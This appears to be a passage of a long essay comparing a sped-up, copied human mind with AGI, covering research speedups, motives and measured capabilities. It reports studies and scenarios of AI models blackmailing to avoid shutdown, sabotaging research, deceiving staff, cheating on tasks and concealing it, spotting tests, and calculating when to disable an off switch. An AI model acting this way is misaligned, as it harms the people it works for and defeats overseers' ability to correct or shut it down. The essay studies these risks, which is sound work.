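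The laboratory work was necessary because scores from computer tests are a poor substitute. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, which describes an earlier protein model, warns that these scores are often of limited value because nobody knows whether a higher score means a more useful protein. Attaching to a target is also just an early requirement for a medicine. As oaoage points out, researchers still have to find out whether the proteins avoid other targets, remain stable, have the intended effect and are safe.

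Rentosertib, a drug found using AI, has got much further. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason. In September, its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced that it had treated the first patient in what it calls the world's first Phase III trial of a drug from generative AI. Phase III is normally the last and largest stage of testing before a company applies for approval.

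金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news article, reports that the trial's researchers plan to recruit 320 patients at 47 hospitals and clinics in China, randomly assign them to the drug or a placebo, and follow them for 52 weeks. They will mainly measure how quickly the patients lose lung capacity. Even if all 320 had joined on the first day, the trial could not have finished before September 2027. Recruitment and the regulators' review will add more time.

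If half of the patients receive the placebo, a trial of this size can detect an effect about a third as large as the normal variation between patients, according to the rule of thumb. A drug with three times that effect would need only about 18 patients in each group. Its benefit might also show up sooner, though doctors would still want to know whether it lasted. A digital person who thought 100 times faster than a human would experience the 52 weeks as a century. They couldn't make the patients' lungs change any faster, but they could design other drugs in that time.

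Intelligence would help most before the trial begins, in choosing a drug that works. Bilodeau reports that drugs found with AI have tended to do better than others in Phase I, the first tests in people, but that this advantage may not last into later stages. Phase I mostly tests whether a drug is safe, while later trials also test whether it helps. One drug for the nerve disease ALS, which the company Verge Genomics found with AI, failed to get past an early trial. Very few such drugs have reached patients, so it is too soon to tell whether AI is better at choosing treatments or mainly at designing safe molecules.

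### Does Amodei's forecast stop too close to human level?

Some readers thought Amodei's essay was far too modest. He seems to assume that, for 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, the world will contain about a million AIs that are slightly cleverer than the cleverest humans and perhaps 100 times as fast. His critics saw no reason for progress to stop there. Much more capable AIs might capture a large part of the Sun's energy and build computers a million times more efficient than ours, which would make possible many calculations that are impossible today. If these included accurate simulations of the human body, researchers could skip much of the waiting.

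In a note to the essay, Amodei says he expects powerful AI to help create even more powerful AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. As AI got smarter, the other factors would increasingly determine the pace of science. The table above shows diminishing returns for speed. When waiting takes up 10% of a project, going from 100 to 10,000 times human speed only raises the overall speedup from 9.2 times to 10.

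His critics could accept every number in that table, because they argue that cleverer AIs would reduce the waiting. Some thought human-like robots could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. They also doubted that anyone could be confident a bottleneck was unavoidable, when AIs might spend more intellectual effort on it than our whole civilisation has spent on any subject.

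Amodei's evidence partly supports the critics. He argues that the greatest discoveries in biology were tools that overcame a shortage of data or made a complicated system easier to control, and he expects intelligence to find ways around more obstacles over time. So he and the critics mostly disagree about how soon this would happen. The critics are probably right that the obstacles would weaken, but they give little reason to think it would happen quickly. Factories would still have to build the robots, and researchers would have to compare a simulation of the body with real bodies before they could trust it.

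Amodei also writes that a fairly tame future would be good for society, and that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that people could absorb. Some readers took this to hint that he expects people to slow AI on purpose. If they are right, part of his forecast depends on a political choice, and a country that chose differently might move faster.

The objection applies less to the digital person, because the thought experiment fixes their ability at the top of the human range. But they could still have far more than a million copies, and robots to work for them, so the part of the objection about numbers still applies.

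### Delays in harmful projects

Someone trying to do harm would face most of the same delays. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had von Neumann and many of the world's best physicists, but only about 4% of its money went to their laboratory at Los Alamos. More than 80% went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium. A hundred more von Neumanns could have improved the factories' design, but would still have had to wait for workers to build them.

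However, a digital person who ignored laws and consent would escape some of the human constraints. Suppose 4 of the 12 years of waiting in the drug example are spent on paperwork, finding willing volunteers and waiting for regulators. A digital person who skipped these steps would finish in about 8 years. It might save more time if it wanted to cause damage, because it would have no reason to study side effects or meet the standard that a medicine be safe for nearly everyone who takes it.

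Breaking the law would also create delays. A company looking for a cure can order equipment openly, publish its problems and ask specialists for help. Someone working in secret has to disguise purchases and deceive the people they hire, and may lose everything if one of them goes to the police. Whether breaking the law saves time overall would depend on how much of the work needs other people and large buildings.

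Breaking into computers needs very little of either, as AI models showed in the 2026 security tests. An attacker can try an idea and see the result within seconds, so the share of time spent waiting may be close to the 1% in the software example. A digital person working in defence could look for the same weaknesses just as quickly and write the repairs. But hospitals and power companies would still have to install them, often after testing them and waiting until they could safely restart their machines.

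## Would the digital person want to take control?

Whether the digital person attacked a hospital's computers or protected them would depend on their motives. We can at least make a reasonable guess about a copied human's motives, because people have a lot of experience with one another.

### The sympathies of a copied person

The copy would start with the original's loyalties and scruples, so if the original loved her brother and hated cruelty, the copy would too, at least at first. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Shulman, Salamon counts this as an advantage of emulations over AI. A 2011 mailing-list discussion, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, describes human motivation as "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor". AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?*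 reports that Yudkowsky has argued that emulations would probably be safer than AI, though he thought emulations were unlikely.

The person's brilliance may be reassuring too. Amodei suggests that people who are able to kill huge numbers of others may be less likely to want to. Someone who could release a plague is probably disciplined, with a doctorate and a promising career to lose. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post and avoided capture for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, who worked on defences against biological weapons and seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

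A copy would keep the original's disciplined personality but might have much less to lose. Hanson's copied lawyer starts without the original's spouse, job or possessions. If such attachments help restrain clever people, a copy without them would be a little more dangerous than the original.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether emulations would be safer than other kinds of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes the supposed advantages and his doubts about them. People might understand emulations better, but only until someone modified them, and a carefully designed AI might be even easier to understand. Emulations might have human values, but humans are often unkind, so human nature may be a poor template. The transition to advanced AI might also be slower. That would give people more time to keep control,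 but it would make several rival powers more likely, which Bostrom regards as a drawback.

Even well-behaved emulations might later develop other kinds of AI, so humanity would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom thinks emulation would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but he is unsure about its effect on the total risk.

Salamon is more hopeful. She points out that the United States had an atomic bomb four years before any other country. If a country with a similar lead in emulation ran its researchers at 1,000 times normal speed, they would have 4,000 years of subjective time to make AI safe before a rival caught up. This assumes that the researchers would want to spend that time on safety and could bear to do so.

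### Centuries of isolation

A fast copy would have trouble socializing with humans. If it ran 1,000 times faster than a human, a friend's ten-second pause before answering a question would feel to it like nearly three hours. It could talk to other copies, but at first they would all have the same memories and opinions.

Nobody has tested how people cope with anything comparable. In Mars-500, one of the longest controlled experiments on confinement, six men lived in sealed modules in Moscow for 520 days, ending in November 2011. All six finished, though one reported symptoms of depression for most of that time. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 520 days in about twelve and a half hours. Salamon's 4,000 years would be about 2,800 times as long as the experiment. The six volunteers had also passed psychological screening and knew when their confinement would end.

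Vinge and Hanson expected very long lives to damage a human mind. A complete breakdown would make a copy less capable and so perhaps less dangerous, but the early stages could be more dangerous, since a person with a growing delusion may still plan very well. At this speed, a year-long slide into paranoia would take less than nine hours, so all of it could happen while the staff were asleep. Restarting the copy from a backup would help only if somebody noticed in time.

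A copy could also stay sane but drift away from other people. At this speed, a week after last speaking to its brother, it would have lived another 19 years. It might still wish him well, but it would have spent most of its life without him.

### Power with nobody to answer to

AISafety.info warns that an emulation might gain a great deal of power, which has tended to corrupt people. But dictators are a biased sample of powerful people, because most of them wanted power badly and were willing to hurt rivals to get it. The digital person would be chosen only for ability, and may be more like George Washington, who gave up command of his army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797.

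But some rulers cling to power because they have made enemies and can no longer step down safely. A digital person could get into the same position without being ambitious. Suppose the copy fears deletion and secretly puts a backup on a rented server. If it confesses, its owners may delete both versions, so it bribes a technician to keep quiet. Each step makes confessing more dangerous, and controlling the people who could delete it starts to look like the safest choice.

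A person in a virtual world might still have reasons to take control, even though software can provide palaces and feasts at almost no cost. People also want security, admiration and influence over how others live, and the digital person might want real houses for relatives who still had bodies.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest that the risk depends more on circumstances than on character. They think emulation would be safer if it came early, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, with less confidence, that it might also be safer if scientists scanned brains before fully understanding them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Some people in a large first group might be cruel, but the others could work together to restrain them, as people do now.

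Their other main factor is computer security. If owners can protect their computing power, emulation looks comparatively safe, but if thieves can easily take it, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries. Security also affects motives, since many people who would never rob a bank might take something unguarded. The AI break-ins of 2026 suggest that many computers are poorly guarded.

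Digital people could also ruin everyone else without wanting to rule them. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines some biological humans living on income from investments in an economy that emulations dominate. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic, because emulations that clever should find a way to take that income too. Biological humans would then die out unless the emulations chose to support them. Outperforming investors is not the same as taking everything they own, but the article identifies a danger that ordinary decency might not prevent, since people who would never attack a neighbour often help put one out of business by buying from a cheaper shop.

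### Damage and editing

The copy also has to be accurate enough to keep the original person's good character. Bostrom's second doubt about human values was that an emulation might need to be more faithful to preserve them than to do useful work. Brain injuries show that a person's behaviour can change while their intelligence survives. In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the operation to remove it. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt in a reckless business venture, could not keep a job and divorced twice. He wasn't malicious, but he no longer ran his life as he had. An emulation with a similar fault could pass all its makers' tests of ability.

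Owners might also change a copy on purpose. An employer might want one that didn't get bored or homesick. Each change could look harmless, but boredom and homesickness give a person reasons to stop working and go back to other people. Salamon warns that once people start editing emulated brains, the results could become "inhuman fast". A government could use the saved states that Shulman described to keep a copy's goals fixed, and the digital person would then want whatever the government wanted.

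### Does learning from human writing make a mind human?

An AI system has no brother or childhood, though it has processed a lot of writing about both. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly written by people. This training corrects the model based on how accurate its predictions are, regardless of how it arrives at them.

Yudkowsky's comparison with an actor follows from this. A model can predict the next line of an angry letter without being angry, though it has to capture what angry people write. It must also predict love letters and tax forms, and it can't have the motives of all the people who wrote them at once.

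One listener wanted von Neumann's box to be in a human world rather than an alien one, because an AI learns from human material and uses human concepts. The listener thought this material should matter more than the training method, just as different methods for finding the highest point of a curve tend to find the same point. On this view, an army of von Neumanns wouldn't try to kill everyone, even if they strongly disagreed with us about factory farming.

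The comparison with curves is weaker than it looks, because methods that search for a peak usually find one close to where they start, and a curve can have many peaks. Two minds could be equally good at predicting text and still do very different things with a bank account. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing intended values before a final round of alignment training. They found that two models given the same final round could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

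Von Neumann is also an unfortunate example, because he argued for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union even though he knew its people were human. If the listener is right that AI will have human motives, we should expect it to have human faults too, along with the problems of isolation and unchecked power.

Still, Yudkowsky's argument has a gap. A good predictor of human text need not be human inside, but the actor comparison can't rule out that it resembles a human in the ways that affect its behavior.

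### Why most goals make power useful

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI could be dangerous even if it had no human ambition. Bostrom later called this idea instrumental convergence. Whether an AI's goal is to cure a disease or to write a novel, it will usually do better with more money and computers, and it will do worse if someone switches it off. So systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

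A small calculation shows when this applies. Suppose there is a probability *p* that someone will switch the AI off before it finishes its task. It could try to disable the switch, but with probability *q* the attempt fails and people shut it down. Suppose also that the AI dislikes acting without permission, and that this counts against the attempt by an amount *c*, on a scale where finishing the task is worth 1. It does better to disable the switch only if

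*p* > *q* + *c*.

If *p* is 5%, an AI with no scruples should leave the switch alone when an attempt to disable it would fail half the time, but should disable it when the attempt would fail only 1% of the time. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, so good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave. A scruple worth more than 0.04 would be enough to stop the stronger system here. If *p* were 90%, the scruple would have to be worth more than 0.89, nearly as much as the task itself.

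Amodei describes how training might produce a general tendency to seek power. A model is trained on many different tasks, from writing apps to designing drugs. If gaining power helps with most of them, the model may learn to seek it in the real world too, at the expense of humans.

He thinks pessimists have mistaken this vague argument about incentives for a proof. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal by pure calculation, and he says research at Anthropic has found models to be much more psychologically complex than that. He prefers the weaker claim that models behave in many ways nobody intended, and that some of this behavior will be persistent, coherent and destructive. That danger doesn't depend on any particular theory of why a model would seek power.

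Some readers replied that the argument would hold for any kind of mind, because a plan that gains control of more resources will usually achieve more. They added that a system with no tendency to seek control might be too weak for what its developers wanted, and that someone else could then build a stronger one that had this tendency. Others defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent. It might recognise that taking over the world would in theory help it finish a piece of software, but still think only about the code because its training had shaped it to work that way.

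People resemble that agent. More power would help almost everyone get what they want, yet many of the cleverest Swedes became doctors rather than seeking power. So Amodei is right that we can't infer that people will seek power just because it would be useful to them. His critics have a stronger case about systems that developers train to pursue large goals for months against competitors, because that work rewards looking for every advantage.

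### Inherited characters

Amodei pictures a model with something like a human character rather than a single-minded calculator. He thinks models inherit many humanlike motives, or "personas", from the text they first learn to predict, and that later training mostly selects among these. Anthropic has published a similar theory, the persona selection model, to explain why training tends to create humanlike AIs.

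Anthropic tries to make use of this through a constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Lawfare describes the company as trying to build a person, and notes how often the constitution refers to what a good person would do. If the theory is right, developers can at least choose among familiar characters.

Human writing contains many villains, including the rebellious machines of science fiction, and Amodei worries that a model might imitate them. He also imagines models taking moral ideas to extremes, for example deciding that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals. Or a model might decide that it was in a video game whose aim was to defeat all the other players. In these cases the model would cause harm without wanting power for its own sake.

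Some of the odd behaviour in Anthropic's experiments resembled human behaviour. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, it deceived employees and undermined their instructions. In another experiment, they told a model not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei believes the model had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling it to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments.

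The first part of the story is familiar, since people who come to think of themselves as criminals may also commit further crimes. The remedy is much stranger, because few people's characters would depend on whether their employer had forbidden or encouraged the same act. The effect may be fairly general, since InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

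### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause and possible remedies in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and had barely covered situations where the model used tools and acted on its own. As a result, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to.

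Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude. A person who refuses to sabotage a colleague's work would presumably still refuse if everyone called her by a different name. This difference is one piece of evidence that the model's good conduct depended partly on the role it was playing.

Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

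| Extra training | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

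The advice was the most surprising success, because in those conversations the user had the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. It took about a twenty-eighth as much text as the examples that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better.

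In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model had apparently learnt something broader about how an AI behaves.

Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training had included such cases, hardly ever committed blackmail when tested for it, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

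These results fit the idea that a model can learn a character, and that it learns one better from explanations than from examples alone. But the explanations were text that the model learned to write. They changed its conduct, but that doesn't show that it holds the principles as a person would.

Researchers disagree about how well such training generalises. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and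 on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours.

The two findings are compatible, because Chen and colleagues chose problems that researchers already knew how to measure. A digital person or an AGI would face situations that nobody had thought to test. With a copied person, we could at least draw on a lifetime of behaviour in varied circumstances.

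### How often agents cheat

Cheating on a task is a small, measurable example of using improper means to reach a goal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scoring system, defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

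| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All these models learned from vast amounts of human writing, yet the worst cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. One of Google's models cheated almost eight times as often as another. Evidently, human writing alone doesn't determine how honestly a model works, and developers have a lot of influence over it.

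Models cheat more often when the task is hacking. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security exercises under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. Explicit warnings reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strictest instructions, eight models passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more when warned.

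The UK's AI Security Institute also tested five leading models on security tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A person who denies cheating usually remembers doing it and fears the consequences. A model might deny it for a similar reason, or because a denial usually follows such an accusation in human writing.

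None of these agents was trying to seize power. The agent that deleted the file behaved more like a careless employee than a conspirator. But carelessness with other people's property would be serious in a system with the digital person's abilities.

Good test results may also be misleading. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it treat the situation as real, it behaved worse. A model's written reasoning is also becoming less helpful. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of what drives its behaviour could stay hidden. His team therefore looks for signs of bad intentions in the model's internal activity.

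Despite all this, some specialists think current models compare well with people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an Anthropic researcher considers whether he would trust the values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a median human, if each could first think them through more fully. He calls it a close call and would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future systems. His employer makes Claude, so he is not a neutral judge, but his view is a reason not to assume that a copied human must be the safer choice.

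### Human motives that an AI may lack

We can't infer from an AI's intelligence that it will want status, revenge or freedom, though someone who pictures an ambitious genius will expect it to. Humans have such desires partly because their ancestors competed for food and mates, and those who did not fear death left fewer descendants. An AI has no such ancestors, but it might imitate these desires after training on many descriptions of them.

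Picturing the digital person as someone decent is the opposite mistake, because a model can be polite in conversation and then cheat at its work. A reader who has come to like the model may not expect this. In most people, courtesy, honesty and concern for others develop together, so someone who gives thoughtful moral advice is probably fairly trustworthy. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training can strengthen the connection between these traits in a model.

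Either mistake could affect how people treat an off switch. A copied person would probably fear deletion, and might plead or fight to prevent it. An AI could plead in the same words because it was imitating a character, or disable the switch without fear because it had a task to finish.

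## Do AI systems have the abilities of a very capable person?

An AI that wanted to disable its off switch would still need the ability to do it. The thought experiment uses a brilliant human as a guide to what an AGI could do. Some people think this underestimates future machines, which could surpass even a very fast human. Others think it overestimates present systems, which can prove famous theorems but lack the all-round competence of an ordinary employee.

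### A dog's mind at high speed

The prisoner in Vinge's house is only weakly superhuman. Vinge finds strong superhumanity hard to describe exactly, so he imagines a dog's mind running very fast and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Sped up a million times, like the prisoner, the dog would live those thousand years in about nine hours. It might learn every smell in its garden, but it would be no closer to understanding a human concept such as a mortgage.

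Vinge allows that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Copying the dog wouldn't help any more than speeding it up, since a million dogs wouldn't understand mortgages either. If some possible minds are as far above ours as ours are above a dog's, a fast and much-copied human would be a poor guide to them. Vinge guesses that such minds could exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

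The example is convincing about dogs. It doesn't show that any kind of mind exists above the human one.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks no such mind could exist. In his 2011 book The Beginning of Infinity, he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone could explain. He compares this to the history of computers. Early calculating machines could each do only a few kinds of calculation. Later machines that could store and follow any program could in principle do every calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks explanation has a similar threshold, which humans have crossed and dogs have not.

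So Deutsch can agree with Vinge about the dog. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he considers a person whose brain lacks some ability, such as feeling love. Each part of a brain affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out the right ones could do the missing part's job. He concludes that humans and AGIs have the same range of possible thoughts and could differ only in speed and memory.

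A reply in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* is that limits on the brain's capacity also limit what people can understand at all. A truly universal computer has infinite memory and accepts any program, whereas a human brain is finite, can't be wiped and reloaded, and may have built-in habits of thought that no amount of study removes. If a theory is too large for anyone to hold in mind, people can't understand it, even if they could with unlimited time.

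With pencil and paper, a patient person could carry out every step of any computer program, but far more slowly than a computer. At one step a second, a billion billion steps would take a person about 32 billion years, while a single modern AI chip can do them in under half an hour. A rival with that advantage would be as hard to compete with as one that could do things no person could ever do, though Deutsch may be right about what is possible in principle.

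The thought experiment is useful whether Vinge or Deutsch is right. If Vinge is right, it underestimates what an AGI could do, which makes it a cautious starting point. Deutsch's view implies that a human with enough speed and memory is a fully adequate model of an AGI.

But Deutsch doesn't think present AI systems are on the way to becoming such a mind. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that AGIs would be people. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks nobody can test for general intelligence as they would test software, because it consists mainly of choosing what to care about and which problems to work on. By this standard, a system that only answers other people's questions would not be generally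 intelligent, however hard the questions are.

### A profile of human abilities

A more measurable objection is that AI systems are good at some of the things a capable person can do and very bad at others. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests that psychologists use on people, covering ten areas worth up to ten points each.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
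| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In people, mental abilities tend to go together. Hardly anyone would get full marks for mathematics and reading but none for storing new memories, except perhaps after a brain injury. An employer who sees a good degree can therefore reasonably assume that the applicant will remember tomorrow what she learnt today. The table shows that we can't infer one ability from another in this way for AI systems.

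Total scores hide a system's weaknesses because its strengths make up for them. A system could score 90% and still be unable to store a memory. If the scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5 would get zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition requires parity across the whole profile of abilities, so an uneven system fails it whatever its total. The digital person acts without being prompted, but the paper notes that the definition leaves it unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

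GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had the full ten points for mathematics, so a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher.

### Tasks that take a person a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no such ceiling. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, if a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's chance of success is

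1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than the person.

Until recently, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models, and it warned that estimates of task length above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

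That is a tenfold increase every year. A working year is about 50 working weeks, and going from one week to 50 takes between five and six doublings, so at this rate models would manage year-long tasks about 20 months from now. These would still be METR-style tasks, with clear instructions.

A week-long horizon is also less impressive if the work has to be reliable. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1 (an invented value), the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks.

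The exact horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however he varied the analysis. But he thought the human times could plausibly contain a systematic error large enough to change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

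AI systems' abilities are uneven even within METR's tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, there were about a third that it solved on every attempt, another third that it failed on every attempt, and the rest had mixed results. A person who could do the first group would probably manage many of the others.

### Physics and mathematics

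The best models now match or exceed specialists on well-defined problems in science. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each of which a world expert could typically solve in a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without human hints, at an average cost of $2.33.

One problem concerns the Page time, a turning point in how a black hole releases information. It asks for a calculation in four dimensions, similar to one that a published paper had done in five. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to solve it. Two weaker models copied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that an expert would notice. GPT-6 Astra got it right. In several other cases, Chandra and colleagues first marked its answer wrong and then discovered that the error was in the expert's solution.

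The problems cover so many subfields that the team doubts any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. The model's breadth resembles that of the composite digital person, who matches the best specialist in every field. The model also solved 46 problems without internet access, apparently because it had memorised much of the physics literature.

The results in mathematics are more dramatic. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the headline news in mid-2025 was that AI models had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are spread out, on 20 November.

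AI systems still fail at most of the open problems people give them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372, including about 234 full solutions (63% of the 372, or 6% of all the problems it tried). A human mathematician who solved one or two of these problems would have had a very good career. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which computers might be expected to be good at finding by search.

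Some of these proofs offer mild support for Deutsch. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses from mathematicians, including Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed unrelated. A mind that perfectly remembered everybody's tricks, and had time to try them all, might do this without any kind of thought that humans can't have. But a few recognisable proofs don't show that people will be able to follow every future one.

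Being superhuman at mathematics also doesn't bring immediate power. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he is sure some uses would follow once people understood the ideas.

### Choosing what to work on

The best models do worse when nobody can check the answer quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one such task in METR's November update was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most people would probably fail the test-design task too, but the comparison is fair because the digital person is supposed to match the best specialists.

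Physicists have noticed something similar. Chandra and colleagues write that a good researcher who finds a problem too hard will look for a simpler one that is just as interesting, and that current agents are not good at this. When asked to suggest new problems, agents dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The team acknowledges that it can't quantify these impressions. Responding to OpenAI's release, the mathematician Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are.

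Training probably explains much of this. Reinforcement learning works most easily where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where success is easy to check. It may take ten years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. If this explanation is right, judgement will improve more slowly than calculation, though developers may find ways to train judgement.

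### Memory, learning on the job and hands

METR compares its time horizons to what a new employee or freelancer could do, because its tasks need little background knowledge. Someone who has worked at a company for a year is much more useful than a newcomer, because she knows things like which customers complain and why the last attempt at a project failed. The digital person would learn this as any human does.

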